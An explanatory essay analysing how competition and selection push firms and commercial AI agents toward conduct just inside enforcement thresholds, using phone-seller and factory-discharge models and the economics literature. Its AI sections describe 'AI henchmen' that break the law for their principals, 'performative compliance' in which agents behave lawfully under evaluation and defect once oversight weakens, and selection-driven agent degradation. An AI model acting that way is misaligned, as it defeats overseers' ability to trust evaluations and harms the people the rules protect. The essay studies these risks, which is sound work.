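# Competition and conduct at the edge of enforceable rules, among firms and AI agents

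## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Regulators, courts and online marketplaces can enforce a rule only where they can detect a breach and punish it. Inspectors see only a sample of what firms do, instruments have errors, and a prosecution has to be worth its cost, so some breaches go unpunished. One view is that competition therefore favors the firms that go as close to the point of punishment as they safely can, even if the authorities punish everyone who goes past it. The claim also covers commercial agents, which are AI systems that act in a market for a firm or user and whose owners judge them by results such as revenue, growth or completed tasks.

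Suppose two such agents sell refurbished phones on one marketplace. The marketplace lets sellers label a phone "like new" only if the battery holds at least 90 percent of its original capacity. It buys and tests some of the phones, but because the test is imprecise, it suspends a seller only when batteries test below 85 percent. The first agent labels phones at 95 percent or more, and the second labels phones at 86 percent or more. Suppose each sells 1,000 phones a month, of which 300 reach 95 percent and another 500 fall between 86 and 95, and the label adds $30 to the price. The marketplace suspends neither agent, and the first earns $9,000 a month from the label while the second earns $24,000.

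The 90 percent mark is the legal line, where conduct starts to break the rule as written. The 85 percent mark is the enforcement threshold, where the enforcer is likely in practice to detect and punish conduct. Here the threshold is on the unlawful side of the line, but it can also be on the lawful side. If the marketplace suspended sellers after a handful of complaints, and buyers complained about batteries at 92 percent, a seller could lose its account without breaking any rule. An agent's margin is its distance from the enforcement threshold, which is ten points for the first seller and one for the second. Edge conduct is conduct with a small margin, chosen because the agent gains by moving closer to the threshold. Because the margin is measured from the threshold, edge conduct can be lawful where enforcement is strict, and an agent can break the law with a comfortable margin where enforcement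 is lax.

### Three kinds of edge conduct

The second seller's phones between 86 and 90 percent breach the rule, but by too little for the marketplace to act. Other breaches go unpunished because the firm hides them. This is evasion, which means breaking the law and concealing it. Avoidance, by contrast, reduces an obligation by means that the law permits or leaves unsettled.

Some edge conduct defeats a rule's purpose without breaking any rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects examples from outside AI. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a "light truck", a class with lighter environmental requirements. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce similar crops that fell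 outside the legal definition.

In other cases nobody yet knows whether the conduct is lawful. The EU's AI Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and work with some autonomy, and a firm might argue that software which only advises a human falls outside that definition. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had yet to interpret the Act. A firm that relies on an untested argument can lose, as several defendants in US patent cases did when they claimed an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue.

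Yew and colleagues use an older word, "avoision", for conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion. To qualify, the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and pay better than ordinary compliance. The light truck meets this test, but the 87 percent battery fails the first part. Estimates put the cost of complying with the Act as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17 percent on top of development costs, while fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so a firm has reason to shed obligations while staying within the text. One of their examples is the Act's compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and adds duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a developer might stay just below that figure with a model about as risky as those just above it. Their examples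 are mostly hypotheses argued by analogy, because the Act was too new to have much of a record. They don't consider all such conduct harmful, because exploitable loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation.

Gray-market practice overlaps with all of this. The term covers trade through unauthorized channels, such as when a dealer the brand never approved imports its genuine goods. It also covers businesses that rely on a gap or an unsettled point in the rules.

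### Selection without intention

The second agent in the phone example may not have meant to exploit the marketplace's test. Its owner may have bought a cheap battery meter that reads four points high. The owner still gets the $15,000 a month and can spend it on lower prices or more stock. Competing sellers see the results and copy the listings. The first agent is undercut and loses sales until its owner switches it off. Competitive selection among firms ordinarily works this way. The more profitable firms grow or are imitated, while others shrink or exit.

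AI agents add faster channels of selection. A firm can try three models for a quarter and keep the one that sold the most, copy a successful agent's instructions into a thousand others overnight, or retrain a model with revenue as the reward. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the selection pressures on AI, because these determine which models people use, copy or ban. It distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing is able to adapt. If a single agent cuts corners when its instructions mention a competitor, it has responded to competitive pressure, but its response is little evidence of which agents will be in use next year.

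*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines which ones do. Most commercial agents today are closer to the breeder scenario, but that is less reassuring if the people selecting them look only at revenue.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that selection needs no intention. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other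 charged only for output, at 1 unit per token (a word or piece of a word). Each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts had access to the payment rule, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory.

A typical agent in the second market used 309 tokens in the first round, so it was losing about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. By round 25, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent. Late prompts in this market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random, to check whether the rewording alone could explain the drift. Accuracy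 rose in that version, if anything, so selection caused the collapse.

In effect, nobody enforces a quality standard in the second market, and quality disappeared although no agent set out to cheat. However, the experiment has no enforcement threshold, so its agents could not choose how close to come to one. It supports the idea that earnings can change a population of agents without the agents intending it, and it does not show whether conduct at the edge of the rules is profitable. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to that question, but only warns that agents tuned for market outcomes may "deliberately or unintentionally" exploit weak metrics and routing policies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says that economists have the tools to answer the question of how competition shapes the agents that firms train and deploy.

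### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the claim rests on four premises:

1. Agents under the same rule differ in the margin they keep.
2. Up to the enforcement threshold, a smaller margin earns more.
3. Punishment falls mainly on conduct beyond the threshold.
4. Earnings decide which agents spread.

If all four conditions hold, the average margin shrinks. Punishing violators does not reverse this, because it removes the agents that cross the threshold and leaves those that stop just short of it. Heavier fines can widen margins, but mainly where agents are unsure where the threshold is and want room for error.

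Each premise can fail. If most sellers run the same model with the same instructions, selection has little variation to act on. Such a market also faces correlated removal, the shutdown or exclusion of many copies of one agent at once because they share a model or an operator. This makes a small margin much riskier for whoever runs the copies. The third premise fails where enforcers go after conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, or make so many mistakes that they penalize careful agents too. The fourth is weak in markets where cheap capital or a patent matters more to growth than this month's earnings.

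Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In the phone market, if a suspension would cost the second agent $300,000, a 5 percent chance of one each month cancels its whole advantage. A reputational penalty is the loss a firm suffers, on top of fines and damages, because customers, investors or partners trust it less. It could also cancel the advantage, even without a suspension.

There is also some direct evidence against the premise. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports a tournament in which ten AI agents competed for points by choosing content of varying harmfulness, and some choices drew a removal penalty. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. By the study's estimate, nine of the ten would have scored higher if they had replaced their most harmful picks with their safest kind. I don't read this as a refutation, because the two lowest-scoring agents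 chose the most harmful tier around nine times in ten and had removal rates of 25 and 29 percent. They were well past the threshold, where losses would be expected if the claim is true. But the estimate for the other agents counts against the idea that leaning toward the forbidden side is generally an advantage.

### Three predictions

The argument predicts bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or measurements just on the unpunished side of a threshold. In the phone market, "like new" batteries should bunch at 85 or 86 percent and be scarce just below 85. Where the legal line and the enforcement threshold differ, the location of the bunching would show which one sellers aim for. Phone sellers would bunch at 90 percent if they aimed to meet the rule and at 85 if they aimed only to avoid punishment. Bunching cannot show that competition caused it, because a monopolist that had worked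 out the marketplace's tolerance would bunch in the same place.

A further prediction is that, under the same rule and enforcement, margins will be smaller where firms have more rivals or thinner profits. Testing this takes care because crowded markets may also get fewer inspections per firm, which would move the threshold itself.

The most demanding prediction is that firms at the edge gain market share from those that hold back. It tests selection most directly, and checking it requires following firms over time. Data from a single point in time showing that large firms operate close to the edge would not settle it, because those firms may have grown large first and then paid for the lawyers who found the edge. The claim would be in doubt if firms' distances from the edge stayed wide and varied through years of hard competition, or if firms at the edge kept losing market share to cautious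 ones.

### Agents built to obey

All of this assumes that agents, or the people who choose them, respond to punishment and not to the rule itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents that respond to the rule. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or firm it acts for, but refuses to break the law for them, whether or not anyone would catch it. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves the principal on balance. A henchman can still be careful, like a drug smuggler who keeps scrupulously to the speed limit. The idea draws on the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about law only as a forecast of what will happen to him. In the terms used above, the henchman is guided by the enforcement threshold, while the law-following agent is guided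 by the legal line.

A law-following phone seller would use the label only for phones at 90 percent or above, however lax the marketplace's test. It would therefore give up the premium on every phone between 86 and 90 percent, and a seller that kept the premium could undercut it. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize this problem. They write that a law-following constraint is a tax from the principal's point of view, and they expect a "healthy demand" for henchmen unless the law discourages them. They also don't think punishment after the fact is enough where the stakes are high, because breaches by capable agents may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and the corporate defendant may be unable to pay. In such settings, they want agents tested for law-following before deployment.

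*Law-Following AI* allows agents to run some legal risk and does not require them to obey every law. Its case is firmest for agents that exercise government power. It leaves open what requirements it would support for private commerce, which includes the phone sellers. It also lists as an open problem that law-following agents would have strong incentives to find gaps in the law and exploit them before lawmakers can close them. Such an agent would avoid the unlawful conduct in the 87 percent battery example but would still use the legal gap in the light truck example.

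*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may exploit loopholes in the wording. An agent trained on the law's spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the contested questions of value that law-following AI was meant to avoid. The paper also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent may learn to behave lawfully under evaluation and stop once oversight weakens. Such an agent would pass its tests before deployment and then break the law for its principal.

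There is also disagreement about whether private firms need such agents at all. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought liability rules adapted from employment and corporate law could give private firms adequate incentives. Others doubted this, partly because insurers would end up paying the claims, and in the comparable field of cybersecurity, insurance seems to have done little to improve security practices.

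## How close to the line a profit-seeking firm goes

Whether liability gives private firms adequate incentives depends partly on how a firm behaves when it treats punishment purely as a cost. In the standard account, Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay), a person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. A risk-neutral firm breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times the penalty. If breaking a rule earns $6,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, the expected fine is $5,000, so the firm breaks the rule.

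Only the product of the fine and the chance of being caught matters to a firm that maximizes expected profit. A government could therefore halve its inspections, double the fine and deter just as much for less money. At the limit, this argument favors very rare inspections and very large fines. The argument weakens if offenders enjoy risk, because a higher chance of conviction then deters them more than an equal percentage rise in the penalty. Becker cites estimates from US state data on seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

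Models of this kind mostly gave the offender two options, such as to murder or not to murder. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, let the offender choose how far to go. A firm picks a level of conduct x and gains B(x) from it, without knowing exactly where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the probability that the court finds x over the line. With a fixed fine K, expected profit is B(x) − K·F(x), and at the firm's best choice short of any upper limit

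B′(x) = K·F′(x).

The left side is the gain from one more small step, and the right side is the resulting rise in the expected fine. A firm has reason to hold back when its chance of punishment is climbing steeply, even if that chance is low, but not when the chance is high and constant. The usual advice is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. For conduct that comes in degrees, Calfee and Craswell instead divide the extra harm from one more step by the extra probability.

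They mainly study vague laws, such as a duty to take "reasonable" care, but they note that a clear line gives a firm the same incentives at the margin if the enforcer makes random errors in measuring its conduct.

### A factory with a discharge limit

Suppose a factory may discharge up to 1 tonne of waste a month. Each tonne it discharges saves it 10 in treatment costs, with all money in thousands of dollars, and its pipes can carry at most 1.5 tonnes. An inspector comes in one month out of ten, without warning, and imposes a fine of 100 if the reading is above 1. The readings are right on average, but their errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation s. The legal line and the enforcement threshold are both at 1 tonne, so the factory's margin is 1 − x, and its expected profit from discharging x tonnes is

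10x − 0.1 × 100 × Φ((x − 1)/s) = 10x − 10Φ((x − 1)/s).

Here Φ((x − 1)/s) is the probability that the reading is above 1. With a perfect instrument, the factory would discharge exactly 1 tonne and earn 10. Discharging 1.5 tonnes would earn another 5 but add 10 in expected fines, so it fails Becker's test.

With an imperfect instrument, the factory weighs a gain of 10 per tonne against an expected fine that rises at the rate (10/s)·φ((x − 1)/s), where φ is the height of the normal curve. Setting the two equal gives

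φ((x − 1)/s) = s.

If s is 0.1, the curve has a height of 0.1 at 1.66 standard deviations from its center, so the factory stops 0.166 tonnes short of the limit, at about 0.83, and earns 7.86.

The equation has another solution at about 1.17 tonnes, but profit is lowest there, at only 2.14. Beyond it the factory is almost certain to fail any inspection, so more waste adds savings and hardly any extra risk. Profit rises again, but only to 5 at the cap of 1.5 tonnes, still less than 7.86.

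| Error s | Fine | Best discharge | Margin | Chance of failing an inspection | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 9.44 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 7.86 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 12% | 6.45 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 1.5 (the cap) | none | 92% | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.3% | 6.95 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.03% | 6.27 |

More accurate measurement quickly shrinks the margin a firm keeps from the line, while heavier fines widen it only slowly. A fine ten times as large moves the margin from 0.17 to 0.27, and another tenfold increase moves it to 0.35. Fines have this limited effect because large measurement errors are very rare under a normal curve, so a small step back removes most of the remaining risk. If inspectors sometimes made gross mistakes, heavy fines would push firms back further.

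The row for an error of 0.35 shows that noise does not always make firms careful. Calfee and Craswell separate two effects. A firm that might escape punishment for a violation has less reason to comply, but moving further from the line also lowers its chance of being punished, which can lead it to do more than the law requires. For the factory, the second effect is stronger while the error is moderate. Once the error is large, cutting the discharge reduces the chance of a fine too little to be worthwhile, so the factory discharges all it can. They also show that risk aversion gives firms more reason to be cautious, so a manager who would lose a job over a fine might stay well below 0.83.

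A working penalty should therefore lead a firm to comply with a small margin. This doesn't require rivals or bad intentions, although selection among many firms may add to the effect. As in the phone market, the firm's choice depends on the enforcement threshold. If the inspector ignored every reading below 1.2, the factory would discharge 1.03 tonnes and breach its permit every month. A firm that doesn't know about such a tolerance faces more uncertainty than the instrument alone creates, so it has a reason to find out.

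### When a small margin does harm

In Calfee and Craswell's model, the best level of conduct for society is the point where doing slightly more would cause as much harm as good. If the discharge limit is at that point, staying slightly below it is harmless, but staying far below it is wasteful because the factory pays to treat waste whose discharge would do less damage than the treatment costs.

A firm can obey a rule and still cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, if the limit is a poor proxy for that harm. Suppose the limit applies to each permit holder, and the owner splits the factory into two companies with a permit each. Together they could legally discharge nearly 2 tonnes. A limit on total weight is also a poor proxy if the damage comes from one metal in the waste. Chrysler's "light truck" was a similar case, because reclassifying the car didn't change its emissions.

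A line can also become a worse proxy as enforcement improves. A regulator might have chosen the 1-tonne limit years ago, when instruments had an error of 0.1 and factories discharged 0.83 tonnes, and found that level of pollution acceptable. With new instruments that have an error of 0.02, every factory could go up to 0.95. Total pollution would then rise by 14 percent, while fewer factories would fail inspections than before. The regulator could undo this rise by lowering the limit to about 0.88. Calfee and Craswell recommend adjustments of this kind because, under uncertainty, the official standard that produces the best conduct may differ from that conduct. They add that nobody knows much about how changes in wording affect courts' decisions.

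### Spending on concealment

So far the factory can lower its risk only by discharging less. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) lets offenders also spend money to lower their chance of being caught, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. A higher fine gives a violator more reason to hide, as *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* explains.

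Suppose the factory can spend an amount e each month on concealment, which divides its chance of detection by 1 + e. At the full 1.5 tonnes and with a fine of 100, it earns the most by spending 2.16. This cuts the monthly chance of detection from 10 percent to 3.2 percent and leaves a profit of 9.68. The factory earned only 7.86 by staying under the limit, so the fine no longer deters it from going over.

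A tenfold fine would deter some firms and lead others to hide their discharge better. This factory would go back to discharging 0.73 tonnes. A factory that saved 30 per tonne would still discharge the full 1.5, but it would spend 9 on concealment instead of 2.16, and the inspector would catch it about a third as often.

In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) treats this double effect as basic to law enforcement and counts the money spent on hiding as pure loss to society. After the Enron scandal, Congress broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and in 2003 the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantially obstructive acts. Sanchirico argues that punishing concealment has the same problem, because it discourages cover-ups but also encourages people who still attempt one to hide it better. Sanchirico would rather change how investigators and courts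 gather evidence, to exploit the limits of human memory and reasoning and the fragility of agreements to lie together.

Economists disagree about how far concealment undermines large fines. In a cartel model, Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find that a general rise in fines can increase concealment, which raises the amount the cartel overcharges its customers. In *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais finds that the highest possible fine is always efficient when offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. Even then, tougher policy can produce fewer arrests and more crime. In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach questions the general case against maximal sanctions and argues that the cost of hiding can itself serve as a punishment. If hiding is expensive for offenders, the state may need less prison, which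 is expensive for everyone.

### Surprise and graduated penalties

Much of the deterrence in the factory example comes from surprise. If the inspector announced each visit in advance, the factory would discharge 0.73 tonnes in the month of the visit and 1.5 in each of the other nine. Its average profit would be 14.2 a month, close to the 15 it would earn with no enforcement. Random timing prevents this at little cost, but the inspector's choice of what to inspect also has to be unpredictable. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when several strategies carry the same penalty, many taxpayers choose the ones the government is least likely to find. The chance of detection varies widely from one item on a tax return to another.

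One answer is to raise the fine for violations that are hard to detect. Raskolnikov's *Six Degrees of Graduation* lists likelihood of detection among six ways sanctions can vary. Calfee and Craswell show that a fine equal to the harm divided by the offender's own chance of punishment would give exactly the right incentives. But courts would have to calculate that chance for every defendant, and the results could look perverse, because the worst offenders are often the easiest to catch and so would pay the smallest fines relative to the harm they caused.

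Penalties can also rise with the size of the breach. Under a flat fine, the factory complies when its pipes can carry at most 1.5 tonnes, but if they could carry 1.8 tonnes, it would earn 8 by discharging that much and would stop complying. Once a firm expects the full fine for a small breach, the fine doesn't discourage a larger one. Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence, and Stanley (1995) lists it, with risk aversion, concealment and differences in wealth, among the reasons not to set every fine as high as possible.

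Suppose instead that the inspector fines the factory 200 for every tonne by which the reading exceeds the limit, so that a reading of 1.1 costs 20. A factory discharging at the limit is inspected one month in ten and fails half of its inspections, so it is fined one month in twenty. Discharging slightly more would raise its expected fine by 10 per tonne, which equals what it would save. The factory therefore discharges exactly 1 tonne, however imprecise the instrument is, and would lose more money the further it exceeded the limit.

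The graduated charge removes the incentive for gross violations, but it also removes the factory's reason to keep a safety margin. The factory stayed 0.17 tonnes inside the limit under the flat fine because even a trivial breach could cost 100, whereas the same breach costs almost nothing under the graduated charge. Calfee and Craswell reach the same conclusion about damages that cover only the harm beyond the permitted level. Without a multiplier, such damages can lead firms to comply too little but never too much. A graduated penalty therefore suits a rule whose limit is set in the right place. A penalty that jumps at the limit works better if the authorities want firms to stay well inside it.

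### Vague standards and purpose-based rules

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules, which settle in advance what is forbidden, from standards, which leave it to be decided afterward. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid "hazardous" releases and let a court decide later what counts as hazardous. Rules take more work to write, but firms and courts can apply them easily, so they suit conduct that happens often, such as waste disposal by thousands of dry cleaners. Standards suit situations too rare to be worth studying beforehand.

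Vagueness can be useful where firms operate close to the line. In the factory's case, it has the same effect as a larger s. Doubling the total uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers discharge from 0.83 to 0.76. Kaplow allows that uncertainty and complexity may be desirable against tax evasion, because people who can predict the law exactly can get around it more easily.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, find a different benefit of uncertainty. When the line is certain, people with very different costs of taking care all choose exactly the care the law requires. When it is uncertain, their choices vary, and those who find care expensive take less of it. In the factory example, every factory that saves up to 20 per tonne would stop at exactly 1 tonne if the instrument were perfect. With an error of 0.1, a factory that saves 5 per tonne stops at 0.80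 and one that saves 14 stops at 0.86. This variation is useful where firms differ and a single limit suits few of them. It also means that noisy enforcement can make bunching at the limit less distinct even when every firm is maximizing its profit.

Vagueness discourages useful conduct. At 0.76 tonnes, the factory gives up about a quarter of a tonne that the permit allows, and its profit is 1.4 lower than when the total uncertainty was 0.1. Kaplow points out that clear guidance deters fewer people from behavior that nobody objects to, and suggests defensive medicine, in which doctors take excessive precautions for fear of malpractice suits, as an example of what unclear guidance can cause. But with enough vagueness, as in the 0.35 row, the factory stops trying to comply.

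Purpose-based anti-avoidance rules keep the clear line and add a standard to it. A tax authority may disregard a transaction that has no business purpose apart from saving tax. Similarly, an environmental regulator could count the two companies carved out of one factory as a single discharger. These rules target harmful conduct that stays within the line, which better instruments and larger fines do not address. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, finds that such doctrines make the tax system more efficient by reducing how strongly taxable income responds to taxes. But they identify avoidance imperfectly, so taxpayers distort their behavior. An owner with ordinary reasons for splitting a factory might drop the plan or pay for evidence of those reasons.

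Whether a firm prefers clear or vague law depends on whether the regulator punishes breaches afterward or approves proposals in advance. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* shows that vaguer law hurts even a risk-neutral firm if enforcers concentrate on the worst breaches or punish them more heavily. Vagueness makes it more likely that a breach will turn out to be serious, and the firm gains nothing extra by clearing the standard by a wide margin. Baker and Raskolnikov think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clarity and will accept a less favorable rule to get it. The preference reverses when a firm needs approval before it acts and a cautious regulator approves only proposals that clear the standard comfortably. A vaguer standard then makes it more likely that the regulator will read the law as requiring very little, and a proposal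 that falls far short is treated no worse than one that narrowly fails.

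## When competition selects for edge conduct

The factory with the discharge limit found its best discharge by solving an equation, which few real firms could do. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that competition can lead to much the same result even when nobody solves anything. If thousands of travelers leave Chicago, each on a randomly chosen road, and only one road has gas stations, soon only the travelers on that road will still be moving. An observer might take them for good planners. If the gas stations move to another road, a different group gets through, although no traveler has changed course.

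If factory owners set their discharge by habit or guesswork, those near 0.83 tonnes will earn the most. If they spend the money on expansion, the industry's typical discharge will drift toward 0.83, much as bankruptcies changed the prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. No owner needs to know how accurate the inspector's instrument is, and a survey of owners would not reveal the process. Alchian makes this point about wages. Even if all businesspeople say that higher wages don't change how many workers they hire, firms that already used little labor will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving.

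In this account, a firm can survive without maximizing profit. It has to make some profit and do better than its actual rivals. A cautious factory can therefore last for decades among other cautious factories, but it gets into trouble when a competitor tries a smaller margin.

Firms also copy success, and Alchian warns that success may be luck. Suppose 1,000 factories discharge the full 1.5 tonnes and the inspector closes any that fail an inspection. About one in ten closes each month, yet around 80 are still open after two years, earning almost twice as much as a factory that discharges 0.83 tonnes. A newcomer who studied only the survivors would copy them. Imitation can therefore lead firms to exceed the enforcement threshold as well as to move up to it.

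### Lower prices and poorer owners

Unlike Alchian's travelers, who never change course, owners change their conduct under competition. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, considers owners who are willing to pay for ethical conduct but, as with most goods, buy less of it when they are poorer. Rivals who cut their costs by doing something that most people condemn can lower their prices. This reduces the ethical owner's income, and the owner will then give up less to avoid the same conduct, so the practice can spread even if owners become no greedier.

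Competition between firms spreads corruption when bribes lower the firms' costs. If one firm bribes an official to reduce its taxes or tariffs, its competitors have to pay bribes too or lose customers, and neither the firm nor the official has any reason to tell the police. When an official demands extra money for a permit that the firm has a right to anyway, the bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. This kind of bribery may instead persist because senior officials sell the posts in which bribes are easiest to collect, and honest candidates can't afford them.

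Shleifer also describes how technology companies reported their earnings during the stock market bubble. Many published "pro forma" figures that did not follow standard accounting rules, and some changed their pension assumptions to make profits look higher. Much of this was legal, but some companies broke the law. A high share price made it cheaper to raise money and hire staff, and companies with low share prices risked being taken over by rivals with higher valuations.

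Moral pressure works best on firms with profits to spare. Nike can afford to give up child labor because customers pay extra for its name, while a subcontractor without that advantage may not survive the higher costs. Shleifer expects regulation to fail often too, especially where the state has little power to enforce it. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical behavior and its enforcement.

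All of this rests on examples and reasoning, without measurements of how fast any practice spread. Where enforcement is weak, the same competitive pressure also spreads plainly illegal practices.

### From a tenth of the market to half

Suppose some factories discharge 0.83 tonnes and others stop at 0.5. The edge firms earn 7.86 a month after expected fines, and the cautious firms earn 5 with practically no risk of a fine. Let every firm reinvest its profits, so that it grows by 1 percent a month for each unit of profit. The edge firms' size relative to the cautious firms then rises each month by a factor of 1.0786/1.05, or about 1.027. If edge firms begin with 10 percent of the market, that ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 1 for them to hold half of it, which takes

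ln 9 / ln(1.0786/1.05) ≈ 82 months.

After another 82 months they have 90 percent. Throughout, the inspector fines every violation it finds, and the fines limit the growth of gross violators. A factory that discharges 1.5 tonnes earns only 5 after expected fines and grows no faster than a cautious one.

The speed depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, the edge firm discharges whatever amount is most profitable under the conditions given.

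| Situation | Edge firms' monthly growth | Cautious firms' monthly growth | Months from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.86% | 5% | 82 |
| More accurate instrument (error 0.02) | 9.44% | 5% | 53 |
| Less accurate instrument (error 0.2) | 6.45% | 4.94% | 154 |
| Fine of 1,000 instead of 100 | 6.95% | 5% | 119 |
| Growth of 0.1% per unit of profit | 0.79% | 0.5% | 773 |

Better measurement speeds up the takeover, and a tenfold fine slows it without reversing it. The last row is the most important for real industries. If profits have only a weak effect on growth, the takeover takes more than 60 years, and the limit and the technology would almost certainly change first.

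Price competition makes it harder for the cautious firms to survive. If lower prices reduce every factory's monthly earnings by 6, the edge firms still make 1.86, while the cautious firms lose 1.14, fail Alchian's test and eventually close.

The calculation assumes that the edge firms' advantage stays the same as they expand. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that when prices are fixed and firms grow out of their own earnings, the most profitable type takes over, as Nelson and Winter showed. But when prices depend on which firms have expanded, the ranking of firms by profit can change as they grow. The process may never settle down, and less efficient firms can even drive out more efficient ones.

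### Closure instead of a fine

A regulator could try to stop the takeover by closing factories instead of fining them. An edge firm then keeps its full savings of 8.34 a month until it closes. If the regulator closes a share q of edge firms each month, the group grows by a factor of (1 − q) × 1.0834, compared with 1.05 for the cautious firms. The two groups grow at the same rate when q is about 3.1 percent.

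The actual risk is far lower. The inspector visits one month in ten and an edge firm fails 4.8 percent of inspections, so about 0.48 percent of edge firms close each month. Edge firms still reach half the market after 83 months. Closure makes so little difference because a firm that grows by 1 percent per unit of profit loses the equivalent of 100 units when it closes, equal to the original fine. Factories at 1.5 tonnes do worse than before. They would grow by 15 percent a month, but a tenth of them close each month, so the group grows by only 3.5 percent and loses market share to the cautious firms.

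Suppose the inspector came every month. Factories at 0.83 would close at 4.8 percent a month and fall behind. Factories at 0.73 would close at only 0.3 percent a month and grow by 6.9 percent, so they would outgrow both other groups. Stricter enforcement widens the margin that selection favors, but firms that keep exactly that margin still outgrow firms that keep a wider one.

### Owners with scruples

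Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the idea that fiercer competition wears away a supplier's ethics. In their model, each supplier chooses a price p and a level of conduct a. Better conduct does W(a) of good per unit sold, and the supplier values this at αW(a), where α measures how much it cares. The difficult case is the one where customers prefer worse conduct, such as officials who want bribes or patients who want opioids. To these customers, better conduct is like a price increase of k(a), so sales D depend on the total P = p + k(a). If each unit costs c to make, the supplier's payoff in a simple version of the model is

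(P − c + αW(a) − k(a)) × D(P).

For any total P, the best conduct is whatever makes αW(a) − k(a) largest. The demand function D does not affect that choice, so tougher competition lowers prices without changing conduct. With more competition, good conduct loses a supplier more customers, but each lost customer means less lost profit because the profit on each sale is smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly.

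The result holds only if suppliers care about consequences in proportion to how much they sell, prices are free to move, and the cost of better conduct rises in proportion to output. If a regulator fixes prices, as with taxis and notaries, competition no longer shrinks the profit on each sale. More competition then makes conduct worse if customers prefer worse conduct, and better if they want ethical suppliers.

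The disagreement with Shleifer is largely about α, which stays the same in this formula when the supplier's income falls. In Shleifer's model, owners care less about ethics in practice as they get poorer. Theory can't settle which assumption is better, because that depends on how real owners respond to shrinking profits.

Dewatripont and Tirole also identify an exception, which is the case that matters most for selection. When competition is intense, a highly ethical supplier may be unable to cover its costs unless it behaves like its less ethical rivals. The cautious factory that loses 1.14 a month is in this position. Dewatripont and Tirole would protect such suppliers, and not-for-profit organizations, from competition with ordinary firms rather than weaken competition policy generally.

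For a commercial agent rewarded only on revenue, α is zero. However much competition it faced, it would choose the conduct that sells best, so the theorem gives no reason to expect restraint from it.

### What a firm has to lose

*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) begins with two British scandals in very different markets. The market for payment protection insurance had 6,619 active firms in 2008, and misselling there led to fines of tens of billions of pounds. LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate that some banks manipulated, had between 7 and 18 member banks. The number of competitors alone is evidently a poor guide to misconduct.

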